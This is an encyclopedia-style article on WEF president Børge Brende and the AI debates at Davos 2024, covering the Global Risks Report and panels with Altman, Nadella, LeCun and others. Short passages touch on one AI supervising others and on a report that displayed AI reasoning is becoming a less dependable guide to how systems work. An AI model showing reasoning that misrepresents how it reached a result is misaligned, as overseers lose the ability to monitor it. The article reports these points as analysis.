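# Børge Brende and AI at the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting in Davos

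## The 2024 meeting and the place of AI in it

The World Economic Forum is a non-profit foundation in Geneva that brings company leaders together with governments, international bodies, academics and campaigners. It is best known for its Annual Meeting, held each January in the Swiss ski town of Davos. The 54th Annual Meeting ran from 15 to 19 January 2024 under the theme "Rebuilding Trust", and artificial intelligence was one of the programme's four main subjects. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, a little over a year earlier. Heads of government, regulators and the chief executives of AI companies came to debate what the technology would do, and Børge Brende, the Forum's president, was one of the hosts.

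### The Forum and its president

Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy, founded the Forum in 1971. Member companies supply most of its money; about 1,000 of them were "Partners" at the time of the 2024 meeting. The Forum chooses subjects, invites people, publishes reports and runs working groups between its January meetings, but it cannot make rules for anyone.

In January 2024 Schwab was executive chairman and Brende was president, two jobs that the Forum's statutes kept separate. In an interview that accompanied the World Economic Forum's *Welcoming return for Børge Brende!* (2017), Schwab said that the president has "overall operational responsibility", while he himself kept the strategic and conceptual lead. Brende chaired the Managing Board, the executive body, which answers to a Board of Trustees drawn from business, politics, academia and civil society. He ran the organisation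 from day to day and represented it in public, while Schwab and the trustees set its long-term direction.

When Brende took the post in October 2017, he had been Norway's foreign minister since 2013. Before that, he had been minister of the environment and minister of trade and industry. He had also led the Norwegian Red Cross and worked at the Forum as a managing director.

Neither Schwab nor Brende still holds his office. In May 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Institutional update* (2024) announced that the president and Managing Board would take over full executive responsibility and that Schwab would become chair of the trustees by January 2025. Schwab left the board in April 2025, according to AFP's *Davos meet founder Klaus Schwab steps down from WEF board* (2025). Brende resigned in February 2026 under pressure over past contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had told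 Norwegian television that he met Epstein only in business settings and did not know of Epstein's criminal background. The Forum's co-chairs said an outside review had found no concerns beyond those already disclosed, according to the Associated Press' *World Economic Forum head to resign over Epstein ties* (2026). Alois Zwinggi, another member of the Managing Board, became interim president. On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted to offer the vacant post of chair to Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, who would start in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

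### "Rebuilding Trust" and the AI theme

In its outline of the meeting, the World Economic Forum said it wanted to restore trust at three levels: in the future, within societies and among nations. It named transparency, consistency and accountability among the principles that drive trust. In *Davos 2024*, Schwab (2024) also included AI under the heading of trust, listing the need to ensure that it is "used as a force for good" with reviving economies and responding to climate change as problems that humanity had to handle at the same time.

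People used the word "trust" that week to mean both trust among nations or neighbours and trust in products. The official theme concerned people and institutions, while Salesforce and IBM covered the streets of Davos with advertisements for trustworthy AI.

The programme had four themes. One covered security and how divided countries might still cooperate, another covered economic growth and employment, and another covered long-range plans for the climate, nature and energy supply. The Forum titled the AI theme "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society".

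Under the AI theme, the Forum asked how people can use AI to benefit everyone, and how countries with diverging regulations are balancing innovation against risks to society. It also asked how AI will work with other new technologies, such as 5G and 6G networks, quantum computing and biotechnology. The Forum called AI a "driving force" in the theme's title and based its questions on that assumption. The outline did not include the question of whether developers should hold some systems back, although speakers were free to raise it. Employment had its own theme, so much of the discussion of AI and work fell outside the AI heading.

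The Forum tied the theme to its network of 20 technology centres around the world and to its AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments, academics and civil society bodies. The Forum launched the alliance in 2023 to work on the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI.

### Why AI moved up the agenda

When the Annual Meeting took place in January 2023, ChatGPT was less than two months old and people were still trying it out. Over the following year, boards and parliaments took up generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In December 2023 the European Union's negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act, its general law on the technology. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, who attended Davos for the first time in January 2024.

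The Forum had also been preparing for the January 2024 meeting. In 2017 Schwab was already talking about a campus in San Francisco that would develop principles for AI, blockchain, drones and genetic engineering. In April 2023 the Forum brought more than 100 experts from industry, universities and government to the city for three days, according to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023). They produced 30 proposals, which the Forum published as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI*. The event also led to the AI Governance Alliance, a standing group on AI. A second summit, from 13 to 15 November, drew more than 200 participants. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit* (2023), which announced it, described gains in creativity and productivity alongside "unprecedented risks", including misuse and job losses.

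### The Global Risks Report 2024

Five days before the meeting opened, the Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), produced with the insurer Zurich and the risk adviser Marsh McLennan. Its ranking of global risks over the next two years, the most quoted ranking of the week, put misinformation and disinformation first, ahead of extreme weather. Close to three billion people were due to vote in that period, in countries including India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the report, false information could undermine the legitimacy of the governments they elected, and governments might respond with censorship.

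The category that came first covers false information from any source, and AI had a separate entry in a very different position. But many people took the ranking as a verdict on AI. Chan and Keaten, in *AI is the buzz, the big opportunity and the risk to watch*, an Associated Press report from Davos, gave the top risk as "AI-powered misinformation and disinformation". The Forum also referred to "AI-driven" misinformation in its own press release.

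| Risk, by perceived severity (out of 34) | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1st | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 4th | 8th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29th | 6th |

The wording "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" comes from another question in the same survey, about which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. It ranked second, chosen by 53% of respondents, behind extreme weather at 66%. Respondents could choose up to five of 20 listed risks, and this was the only one that mentioned AI. Someone worried about AI for another reason had to write it in or choose a related risk, such as cyberattacks.

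The World Economic Forum's *Appendix B* (2024) describes the survey method. The Forum sent the survey to its own networks of business, government, academic and civil society contacts between 4 September and 9 October 2023. It received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490 after removing duplicates, near-empty forms and any that took less than two minutes. Of those respondents, 1,312 rated the severity of at least one risk. They scored risks from 1 to 7 for likely impact on populations, the economy or the environment worldwide, once for a two-year period and once for ten years. The Forum then ranked the risks by the simple average of their scores.

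First place means that these respondents, on average, expected false information to do the most damage. The rank is not a probability, and it does not show how far ahead of extreme weather false information stood. The respondents were people within the Forum's reach who chose to answer, not a random sample of experts or the public. The ranking is a fairly good record of what worried that circle in the early autumn of 2023, before the turmoil at OpenAI and the European deal. It is useful here because many of the people who go to Davos come from the same circle. The jump from 29th to 6th is probably the most informative figure for AI. Respondents saw harm from AI as distant and serious, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2034* (2024) suggested that they had its "systemic or even existential" effects in mind, though they were not asked for reasons.

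Comparisons with other years need some care because the Forum changed its categories for this edition. It separated AI from a broader entry on frontier technologies, its collective term for fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology, and moved misinformation from the "societal" group to the "technological" one. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) pointed to the growing presence of technological risks since 2022. Its figures show two places for such risks in the 2022 top tens and five in those of 2026, but misinformation holds two of the five, so some of the growth comes from the change of category. AI itself hardly moved in the ten-year ranking, from sixth in the 2024 edition to fifth in the 2026 one.

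### How much AI, and in what mood

Feingold (2024), an editor at the Forum, put attendance at close to 3,000 people from 120 countries, with more than 200 sessions open to the public. According to the Forum's closing statement, which IT-Online carried, the full programme had more than 450 sessions and workshops. The AI programme looks modest against that total. In *AI takes center stage at Davos*, Nover found more than 30 scheduled events about AI, or roughly one in fifteen, on subjects from chips to healthcare.

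AI was more prominent in the town than on the meeting's timetable. Companies rent the shops along the main street during the meeting, and AI filled the windows where cryptocurrency and "Web3" had been in earlier years. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the Emirati firm G42 sponsored an "AI House" with its own speakers. A giant screen in the conference centre showed AI-generated pictures of birds and tropical streams.

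Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats and runs the Digital Watch observatory, tried to measure what people argued at the meeting by using its own AI tool to follow 49 sessions on AI and digital subjects. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ WEF 2024 in Davos* (2024) reports 3,425 arguments by 221 speakers: 1,975 positive (about 58%), 674 negative (about 20%) and 776 neutral (about 23%).

These figures are less reliable than they look. Software labelled the arguments, and it evidently counted short passages, since it found about one argument per 110 words in transcripts of some 378,000 words. A passing remark on productivity could count as much as a warning about elections. It is also hard to tell what the positive arguments favoured, because praise for strict regulation and praise for a new chatbot might both count as positive. Not all the sessions were about AI. One was on digital inclusion,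 and in another, speakers used words beginning with "cyber" 100 times. The published running time is also inconsistent, given as about 2,137 minutes in one place and just over seven days in another. The first figure is the believable one, as it works out at about 44 minutes a session.

The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024) described heads of state, billionaires and chief executives in Davos as united in their anxieties about AI. "Last year, the conversation was 'gee whiz,'" said Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs. Now people were asking about risks and how to make AI trustworthy. Their fears were practical ones about fake content, lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. Human extinction, which had taken up much of the public argument in 2023, was less of a concern.

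The Post's headline is stronger than its article, which also reports "tremendous excitement" about AI's economic potential and says companies are continuing to invest. The two accounts are also compatible because the Post described a change since January 2023, whereas Diplo counted arguments from a single week and gave no figure for the year before. Attendees could have become much more worried and still spent most of their time on benefits. Diplo counted nearly 14 negative arguments in the average session, enough for anyone listening to notice.

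Before the meeting, the World Economic Forum's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) listed an expected attendance of about 1,600 business leaders and a little over 40 people from trade unions, non-governmental organisations and religious bodies. Many of the companies were selling AI or deciding how to use it, and their executives had good reason to discuss its risks along with its opportunities, because customers will not buy a product they do not trust.

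## What Brende said about AI before, during and after the meeting

Brende seldom mentioned AI when he spoke about the 2024 meeting, although it was one of the four themes. He discussed it in two interviews, one shortly before Davos and one soon after. In the parts of his Davos speeches quoted in news reports, he talked about cooperation in general and once about "frontier technologies". His fullest remarks on AI came almost eleven months later, at a conference in Qatar.

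### Before the meeting

In the World Economic Forum's press release of 9 January, Brende said that turning ideas into action would take collaboration between business and government, and that the meeting would speed it up. He did not mention AI. The Forum covered AI later in the release, in a paragraph on technology, saying it wanted to make the most of rapid advances while managing the risks. The Forum also briefed reporters that afternoon, and its 45-minute recording, *Pre-Annual Meeting Media Briefing* (2024), has no transcript. On the meeting's first day, VOV World quoted Brende calling the political and economic backdrop the "most complicated" in decades, again with no mention of AI.

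He was more direct in an interview with Economy Middle East (2024), a business news site. The benefits of AI "can be enormous", he said, "but there are also grave risks". He cited António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who had urged the Security Council in July 2023 to take up the subject. According to Brende, Guterres had warned that AI could do damage "on an unimaginable scale" unless properly governed. In his speech, Guterres had used those words about the malicious use of AI by terrorists, criminals or states, whereas Brende applied them to ungoverned AI in general. Brende gave no examples of his own, but the site added some from Guterres's speech, including deepfakes and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons or biotechnology.

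Brende's answer to these risks was the Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which he described as a place for its members to develop and carry out guidelines for the ethical use of AI. Guidelines are weak protection against damage on an unimaginable scale, because terrorists will ignore them and companies can do so without penalty.

The article also says that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. It attributes the figure only to "estimates" and doesn't quote Brende using it. The range comes from *The economic potential of generative AI*, a report the consulting firm McKinsey published in June 2023. The report lists 63 business uses, such as answering customers' questions and writing software, and estimates what each would be worth if companies adopted it widely. World output was then a little over $100 trillion a year, so the total is roughly 2.5%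 to 4% of it.

The McKinsey figure is an estimate of potential, not a forecast for any particular year. It doesn't subtract the cost of fraud, false information or other harm. It also doesn't show who would receive the money, which is important for a meeting about trust.

### The speeches in Davos

Brende spoke at the opening session on 16 January. Grabien's *WEF President Opens This Year's Annual Davos Meeting*, a video clip with a short transcript, has the passage closest to AI. "Frontier technologies can add trillions of dollars to the global economy annually," he said, "but we can only unlock these benefits by working together." (Between the two halves he added that economies could become more resilient and equitable.)

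The clip is undated, but it is almost certainly from Brende's speech at the opening session. The Press Trust of India's report of that session, which ran as Rediff's *WEF Davos* (2024), quotes him as saying that the world's most urgent problems "travel without passports" and that cooperation "is possible and is happening". Both phrases are in the clip in nearly the same form.

Brende does not mention AI by name in the passage, and "frontier technologies" covers other fields too, so the trillions should not be reported as his estimate for AI alone. He was also talking only about gains at that point, while Schwab, at the same session, spoke of "unprecedented risks" from technology. The Forum's own account of the day, *Davos 2024 Day 2* (Markovitz, 2024), cites Brende on geopolitics and others on AI, including the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, and company executives.

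The evidence for his closing remarks on 19 January comes from press reports, none of which quotes him on AI. In the Press Trust of India's report, carried as Rediff's *WEF* (2024), he lists rising temperatures, a fragile economy and security problems. CGTN's *Davos 2024 participants call for rebuilding trust amid global challenges* (2024) gives the same three subjects and attributes concerns about AI to "the leaders" at the meeting. Global News' *As event closes, president says not possible to face global challenges alone* includes AI among the topics of the week, but again not in his words. These reports use short extracts, so he may have mentioned AI in a part they left out.

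### The interview after Davos

Brende returned to AI in *We Can Still Create Miracles*, an interview with the Serbian business monthly CorD Magazine. He cited the American employment figures for January, so the interview dates from February 2024 or later. Asked about misinformation in a year of elections, Brende said that new technologies "such as AI" can make the problem worse by creating and spreading false information, but that the same tools can help leaders and civil society groups to "identify and prevent corrupt and disruptive behaviour". He pointed to the Forum's Global Coalition for Digital Safety, a group of companies and public bodies that had released a toolkit for identifying online threats.

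AI can be used both to spread lies and to detect them, but Brende did not discuss whether the second use offsets the first. Someone spreading lies needs only a few to get through, while a detector has to catch most of them before people read them, without flagging true reports. Voters must also trust whoever runs the detector.

In the same interview he said that leaders had to find ways to cooperate on "effectively regulating frontier technologies", even if they disagreed about everything else. In the weeks around the meeting, this was the closest he came to calling for rules.

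### His argument from cooperation

Together, Brende's speeches and interviews make one argument, which he applied to climate, trade, security and technology. Problems and opportunities both cross borders, so countries and companies can only get the benefits by working together. That takes trust, which has fallen because, as he told CorD Magazine, many people do not see what they gain from global collaboration. The results therefore have to be shared more fairly, he argued.

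The word "only" is the weak point, because an opportunity can cross borders without any agreement. OpenAI released ChatGPT to get ahead, its rivals hurried to respond, and people in most of the world had a new tool within months. The McKinsey estimate makes the problem clearer. It adds up what companies could gain by adopting generative AI in areas such as customer service, marketing and programming. To adopt it, a company needs a supplier, not a treaty, and competition among suppliers tends to lower the price.

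Brende called the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19 a marvel of cooperation and trade, with 280 components from 19 countries. Open trade mattered for making the vaccine, as it does for AI, which runs on chips that no country makes entirely by itself. But several companies also succeeded in producing a vaccine while racing one another, and governments failed to cooperate in sharing it. In the first year of distribution, countries competed for supplies, and rich countries vaccinated 75% to 80% of their people while poor ones vaccinated less than 10%.

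Something similar is likely with AI. Competition can produce AI systems and much of the income from them, but it is much less likely to bring them to people who cannot pay or who have no electricity. The case for joint action to spread the benefits is strongest for these people.

The case is stronger for some of the risks. A country can decide by itself how employers may use AI to choose staff, because those employers are under its jurisdiction. It cannot by itself control a criminal group abroad that uses AI to hack its hospitals, or a dangerous system that a laboratory in another country releases to everyone. One government's caution does little against such dangers if other governments do not share it. Brende's second step holds for these dangers and for the fair spread of gains, but it is too strong as a claim about trillions of dollars in growth.

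### Coopetition, and whether it suits AI

Brende suggested that rivals who distrust each other could start with "coopetition", his word for cooperating on shared problems while competing on the rest. He told Economy Middle East that Coca-Cola, Pepsi and Dr Pepper had come together over plastic waste while fighting for the same customers. "If companies – even those who are fierce rivals – can do this, so can countries," he said. Cooperation needs trust, but trust needs cooperation that has already paid off. Coopetition avoids this circular problem because rivals can begin with one shared interest, even if they don't like each other.

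Brende took most of his evidence from climate policy. He cited the Forum's First Movers Coalition, which has more than 90 members, including Boeing and Airbus, and tries to create a market for green technologies by lining up customers for them. He also cited the statement in which the United States and China promised to work together on methane, and the agreement by more than 190 countries at the UN's COP28 conference to move away from fossil fuels.

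These examples show that rivals can sign things together, and Brende claimed little more than that cooperation was possible. They are weaker evidence that the promises get kept. Two of the deals that Economy Middle East describes also have little to do with rivalry, because they are sales between companies in different businesses. Volvo is to supply 1,000 electric trucks to Holcim, which makes building materials, and Microsoft is buying 2.7 million tons of carbon removal from the Danish energy company Ørsted.

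AI poses a further problem because companies compete on how capable their systems are and how soon they can release them, both of which a safety agreement might have to limit. Coca-Cola and Pepsi can deal with their bottles jointly and still compete on taste, price and advertising. Lack of demand was an obstacle for green steel and electric trucks, but not for AI, which customers were already eager to buy in January 2024. Outsiders can also count trucks or measure methane far more easily than they can tell what an unreleased AI system can do.

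Coopetition probably works best outside the industry's main areas of competition, where companies lose little by cooperating. They can warn each other about hackers, agree on ways to label fake images or use the same safety tests. But a company or country that slows down falls behind if its rivals don't, and it may not find out in time whether they have.

In his published remarks from these weeks, Brende named no particular rule for AI, did not say who should enforce one, and did not discuss people losing control of AI systems. The first two omissions fit his role, since the Forum cannot make rules and its president had to host governments that wanted different ones. Asianet Newsable later quoted him as saying that the Forum tried to influence events but did not want to "over-communicate, because that's counterproductive". His silence on human control is more surprising, given how much of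 the public debate in 2023 had been about it.

### The "algorithm above the algorithms"

On 8 December 2024, Brende was on a panel about the geopolitics of AI at the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar, according to The Peninsula's *Experts at Doha Forum call for turning AI into tool* (2024). The Sociable's *WEF president calls for an algorithm to control other algorithms* (2024) quoted him as wanting "an agreement on the algorithm above the algorithms", and perhaps an algorithm to ensure that the others worked in the interest of humankind.

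Brende seems to have treated two separate proposals as one: an agreement between governments and a piece of software that checks other algorithms. Using one AI system to monitor another is a reasonable safety measure, but people would still have to decide what the software should count as humankind's interest, who installs it and who checks it. The remark was an aside on a panel, and it would be unfair to treat it as a plan. It is still notable because Brende said in it that humans should be "on top of the algorithms and not the algorithms on top of the humans".

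That line comes from the full text of the article, which a news site reposted as Boorghani's *WEF President Advocates for a Supervisory Algorithm to Guide AI* (2024). In it, Brende also said that generative AI could raise productivity by 10% over the coming decade, or about 1% a year. If world output rose by the same proportion, it would be about $10 trillion a year higher by the end of that decade. This is more than twice the top of McKinsey's range, though the two figures measure different things. Brende added that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could do a great deal of good.

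He was also more specific about the risks than he had been in January. He said cybercrime could cost $10 trillion a year by 2025, and that the United States and China should agree to stop it. He worried that Africa would miss the AI revolution because only 20% of its people had internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that tracks this, put the share at about 38% that year, which still left most Africans offline.

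The reason he gave for rivals to cooperate had changed most. In Davos it was trust, but in Doha he hoped there was "enough self-interest" for the big players to "agree on some traffic rules". Many traffic rules nearly enforce themselves, because once everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. Some AI rules could work like that, such as common technical standards. A promise not to race is more like a speed limit, which drivers gain by breaking and police have to enforce. Brende had said on the same panel that both countries expected the winner in AI to be the leading power. If they believe that, self-interest gives them a reason to keep racing as well as to talk.

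### His last Davos as president

By January 2026 Brende was talking about AI mainly as a source of growth. In ANI's *WEF Chief Børge Brende warns debt, geopolitics as key threats* (2026), he said that "despite geopolitical fragmentation, the global economy has shown resilience", and he credited technology, "particularly AI and clean energy", with reshaping growth prospects. GMT8 Press' *President of the World Economic Forum* (2026) reported him as saying that new technologies, led by AI, had replaced trade as the engine of growth.

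This is in tension with what he had said in 2024, that the world could unlock the trillions only by working together. In 2026 he described a fragmented world in which AI was driving growth anyway. He still called for dialogue and cooperation, but now mainly to avoid an escalation that would put the growth at risk. He ranked a major war as the greatest danger, and told Asianet Newsable that it was unlikely but would be "dramatic" if it came. He mentioned AI only once in his closing speech of 23 January, in a passing reference to "unlocking potentials for responsible AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Closing Remarks* (2026).

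He resigned the following month. Doha Forum's *Børge Brende* now lists him as chief executive of Kvigtinden Advisory, where he advises companies and institutions on geopolitics and trade.

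## What Sam Altman and other AI leaders argued

Chan and Keaten reported that Sam Altman drew big crowds in Davos. His main appearance was on 18 January, on a panel called "Technology in a Turbulent World", moderated by Fareed Zakaria of CNN. The other speakers were Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, Julie Sweet of the consulting firm Accenture, Albert Bourla of the drug maker Pfizer and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister. The World Economic Forum published a 48-minute recording, *Technology in a Turbulent World* (2024), and a transcript made by speech-recognition software.

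### Tools with deep flaws

Zakaria began by raising two opposite worries, that AI would end humankind and that it still couldn't drive his car. Altman conceded that systems like ChatGPT were "often totally wrong" and that nobody should want one driving a car. But he took their popularity as a good sign, because people had worked out what to avoid using them for and what to use them for, such as suggesting ideas or writing code that a person then checks.

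Hunt and Benioff had encountered these flaws themselves. When Hunt asked ChatGPT whether he was a good chancellor of the exchequer, it replied that he was not the chancellor. At a dinner the night before, an AI system had described one of the guests at Benioff's table as a member of a hospital's board, which she denied. Both stories support Altman up to a point, but in each case someone present already knew the answer, while a stranger looking up the same guest would have had no reason to doubt the AI's response.

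Altman said a harder problem would come when a system is right 99.99% of the time "and you let your guard down". Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, had described an experiment on this at a public session the day before (World Economic Forum, 2024). Her team set off a fire alarm, filled a building with smoke and had a robot lead people away from the marked exits. People kept following the robot even after it made mistakes.

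Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and then head of the start-up Inflection AI, told the same audience to be sceptical of current models. He put their factual accuracy at 80% to 85% and expected it to reach 99% to 99.9% within three years. Part of that gain disappears if people stop checking. Someone who checks nine in ten answers from a system that is right 85% of the time would miss about 15 of the 150 errors in every 1,000 answers. If the same person stopped checking once the system was 99% accurate, they would miss 10, only about a third fewer, even though the system made one-fifteenth as many errors.

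Inflection's chatbot, Pi, showed a permanent notice that users should not trust it, and suggested a break after half an hour. Howard's experiment gives some reason to doubt how well such notices work, because the people in the smoke could see the exit signs.

### What would be left for people

Zakaria then asked what the "core competence of human beings" would be if AI could out-analyse them and perhaps show more empathy. Altman answered that people know what other people want and care about who made a thing. He said that chess is more popular than ever, long after a computer beat the world champion, and that almost nobody watches two machines play. He also said that when he finishes a book he loves, he looks up the author's life. He expected most jobs to become more like his own, which he described as deciding what to do and getting others to do it. He admitted that this technology "does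 feel different", because general-purpose thinking is so close to what people value in themselves.

Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, found Altman's answer unconvincing. The answer holds for work in which customers are paying for a person's involvement, because a more capable machine cannot replace that, but few people care who processed their invoice. And if everyone is to move up to making decisions, AI has to remain worse than people at making them, which Altman gave no reason to expect.

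Suleyman expected that within three to five years there would be "digital people" that could hold a conversation as well as he could and might sometimes say they were suffering. Many humans would then want to give them rights. He thought society should decide beforehand that it is "for humans only", just as it should keep AI out of election campaigns even where it could be useful. This position does not depend on people remaining better than AI at anything. Its drawback is that it settles in advance what society owes to an AI system that really could suffer.

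The other executives described existing uses of AI. Benioff described a trial of Salesforce's AI at a Gucci call centre with 300 operators, where staff told him that revenue had risen by 30% because people who used to arrange repairs were now selling products too. He was promoting his own software and gave no comparison with a call centre that didn't use it. Bourla said AI had helped cut the chemistry work on Pfizer's Covid pill from four years to four months, because chemists made 600 candidate molecules instead of three million.

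Sweet gave the most useful figures on jobs. Accenture once had thousands of people testing computer systems by hand, and that work had almost disappeared by 2015. Even so, its staff grew from 500,000 in 2019 to 740,000 at the time of the panel. A company that is winning new clients can automate work and still add staff, but some of its growth may come at the expense of other firms, so the figures don't show how automation will affect jobs across an economy.

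### Asking an AI to explain itself

Zakaria asked whether people would simply have to trust a "black box". Altman replied that AI systems would be able to explain their reasoning step by step in ordinary language. He said that he could not inspect the 100 trillion synapses in Zakaria's brain, but he could ask for Zakaria's reasons and judge whether each step made sense. He added that researchers would probably be able to see more of what happens inside an AI than inside a human brain.

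No other panellist discussed the point. Howard had made a similar one the day before, saying she trusted technology more than she used to, partly because she could query it.

The argument works well for checking an answer but less well for finding out why someone acted. A mathematician can check a stranger's proof if every step is on the page, but a loan officer can give respectable reasons for a refusal that was really due to prejudice. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the reasoning AI systems display is becoming a less dependable guide to how they work. Explanations are still useful for judging a conclusion, but Altman's comparison with questioning another person is now less reassuring about the system that reached it.

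### Releasing AI in steps

When Zakaria asked why people who feared AI, such as Elon Musk, were wrong, Altman said they were not "guaranteed to be wrong" and that the technology could go very badly. He called OpenAI's approach, iterative deployment, the only way to manage the risk. It means releasing AI systems to the public in steps and correcting them based on how people use them. This would give society time to get used to each system and write rules for it, and the company would learn from what went wrong.

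There is a good case for releasing AI gradually. No laboratory can foresee what millions of people will do with a new tool, and mistakes do less harm while the tool is weak. If companies developed AI in secret instead, the public might first encounter it in a far more powerful form, with no experience of it and no rules for it. But gradual release depends on small steps and mistakes that people can repair.

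Altman also said that techniques for aligning AI, or getting it to act on a chosen set of values, had improved greatly between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 models. But he admitted that he did not think they would work for much more powerful systems, and said "we're going to need to invent new things". Iterative deployment can show that a technique has failed, but someone still has to find a better one before the next model is ready.

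Altman said it was good that people were afraid and that they held companies like his to a high standard, but he was less clear about who should set that standard. He said choosing an AI's values was harder than the technical problem, and that companies had to find a way to get society's views. In Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024), he said he expected ChatGPT to give different answers to users with different values, and that its makers would have to put up with some uses they disliked.

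Two interviews from Davos, published by the World Economic Forum (2024), include more specific proposals for a high standard. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted every country to join a regime for catastrophic risks, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted companies to show how they enforce their own rules on misuse, and to publish an assessment of the effects on human rights before doing business with repressive governments. Companies could do both immediately, and outsiders could check whether they had.

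Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, put more emphasis on precautions before release. In a conversation with Schwab on 16 January, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he said the main lesson of the past decade was to consider unintended consequences alongside benefits, before any harm appeared. He wanted large models to be tested rigorously before launch and then regulated according to their use, so that medical AI would come under medical regulation. Because people might lose control of a self-improving system, he wanted safety rules in place before anyone used large amounts of computing power to build one.

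Nadella and Altman had similar views on ordinary products. Microsoft and OpenAI had put considerable work into the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it, and they kept correcting it afterward. The two men differed more on loss of control, where user feedback would come too late to help.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, faced a version of this problem in April 2026. It restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained. This was still deployment in steps, and the public waited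 only about two months. But Anthropic began with a closed group because an immediate public release would have helped attackers before defenders were ready, so "put the technology in the hands of people" was too simple a rule for such a model.

### The case for open models

Some researchers in Davos wanted to go much further than Altman and let anyone download, study and change the most important AI models. They spoke on 16 January on a panel called "The Expanding Universe of Generative Models", which the World Economic Forum (2024) transcribed. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, moderated. The panellists were Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; Daphne Koller, whose company Insitro uses AI to develop drugs; Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere; and Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI.

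LeCun argued that basic infrastructure, such as the software behind the internet, tends to become open because openness makes it safer and helps it improve faster. He also argued, on political grounds, that people would soon get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and that a handful of companies on the American West Coast could not represent every language and culture. He said people needed a variety of AI systems for the same reason they needed a diverse press.

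Lee asked what students, professors and hobbyists would learn on if one or two companies owned all the models. Koller pointed out that someone with a new kind of data might need a foundation that the big companies had never thought of building. Both agreed with Gomez that companies should also be free to keep some models closed.

Ng thought regulation was the main threat, and said he could almost feel the lobbyists' money at work in Washington. In *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, written after the meeting, Ng (2024) accused big companies of promoting burdensome safety rules to avoid competing with free software. He was pleased to have heard only one person bring up human extinction that week.

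Thompson presented an opposing view from Altman, who had said at a dinner the previous evening that OpenAI could reduce inequality by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and giving it away. LeCun answered that OpenAI had no monopoly on good ideas and had profited from others' published research. Lee, too, preferred to spread the technology as widely as possible.

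They had a strong case on the concentration of power, because a company that gives its technology away still sets the terms. They were less convincing on misuse, and the panel had nobody to challenge them. Asked about criminals in a separate interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast (2024), LeCun said the answer was to keep moving so that defences stay better than attacks. That requires defenders to get the best tools first, but an open release gives them to both sides at once, and the developer can't take them back. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos by keeping the model closed.

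Suleyman, on another panel, doubted that anyone could keep such tools contained for long. He said useful technologies get cheaper and spread to everybody, including people with bad intentions, and he expected the effect to be "massively destabilising". If he is right, closed models can give people time to prepare, but probably not much more.

### What the models of 2024 lacked

The same five researchers disagreed about how far existing technology could go. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. LeCun said this approach was "saturating" because developers had already used nearly all the public text on the internet.

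He supported this with a calculation. The largest models had learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at roughly two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes in total. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the eyes take in 20 megabytes of data a second. That comes to about 1,150 trillion bytes, more than 50 times as much as the models had learned from. In his view, children learn how the world works mainly by watching it and acting in it, and nobody knew how to get machines to do the same.

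The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains. One second of vision is much like the next, while a page of text may hold the results of years of work. Children born blind receive almost none of that visual data and still learn to understand the world through touch, hearing and conversation. LeCun's broader point, that text leaves out a lot of what people know, doesn't depend on the ratio.

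LeCun's remedy was a "world model", which takes the present state and a possible action and predicts what would happen next. An AI with a good world model could compare several actions and choose the one that would reach its goal. It would not need to predict every detail, just as someone who sees a pen slip from a hand knows it will fall without knowing exactly how it will turn in the air. LeCun thought that once such systems worked, nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model.

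Koller agreed about the physical world but thought cause and effect mattered more. She said babies learn by doing something and seeing what happens, whereas language models only pick up associations. She wanted AI to design experiments, from dropping a pen to putting five chemicals into a cell. Gomez said models stopped learning once companies released them, and that it was becoming difficult to find people who knew enough to teach them. Anyone could once have improved a model's writing, he said, but developers now needed graduate students and would eventually run out of people to ask.

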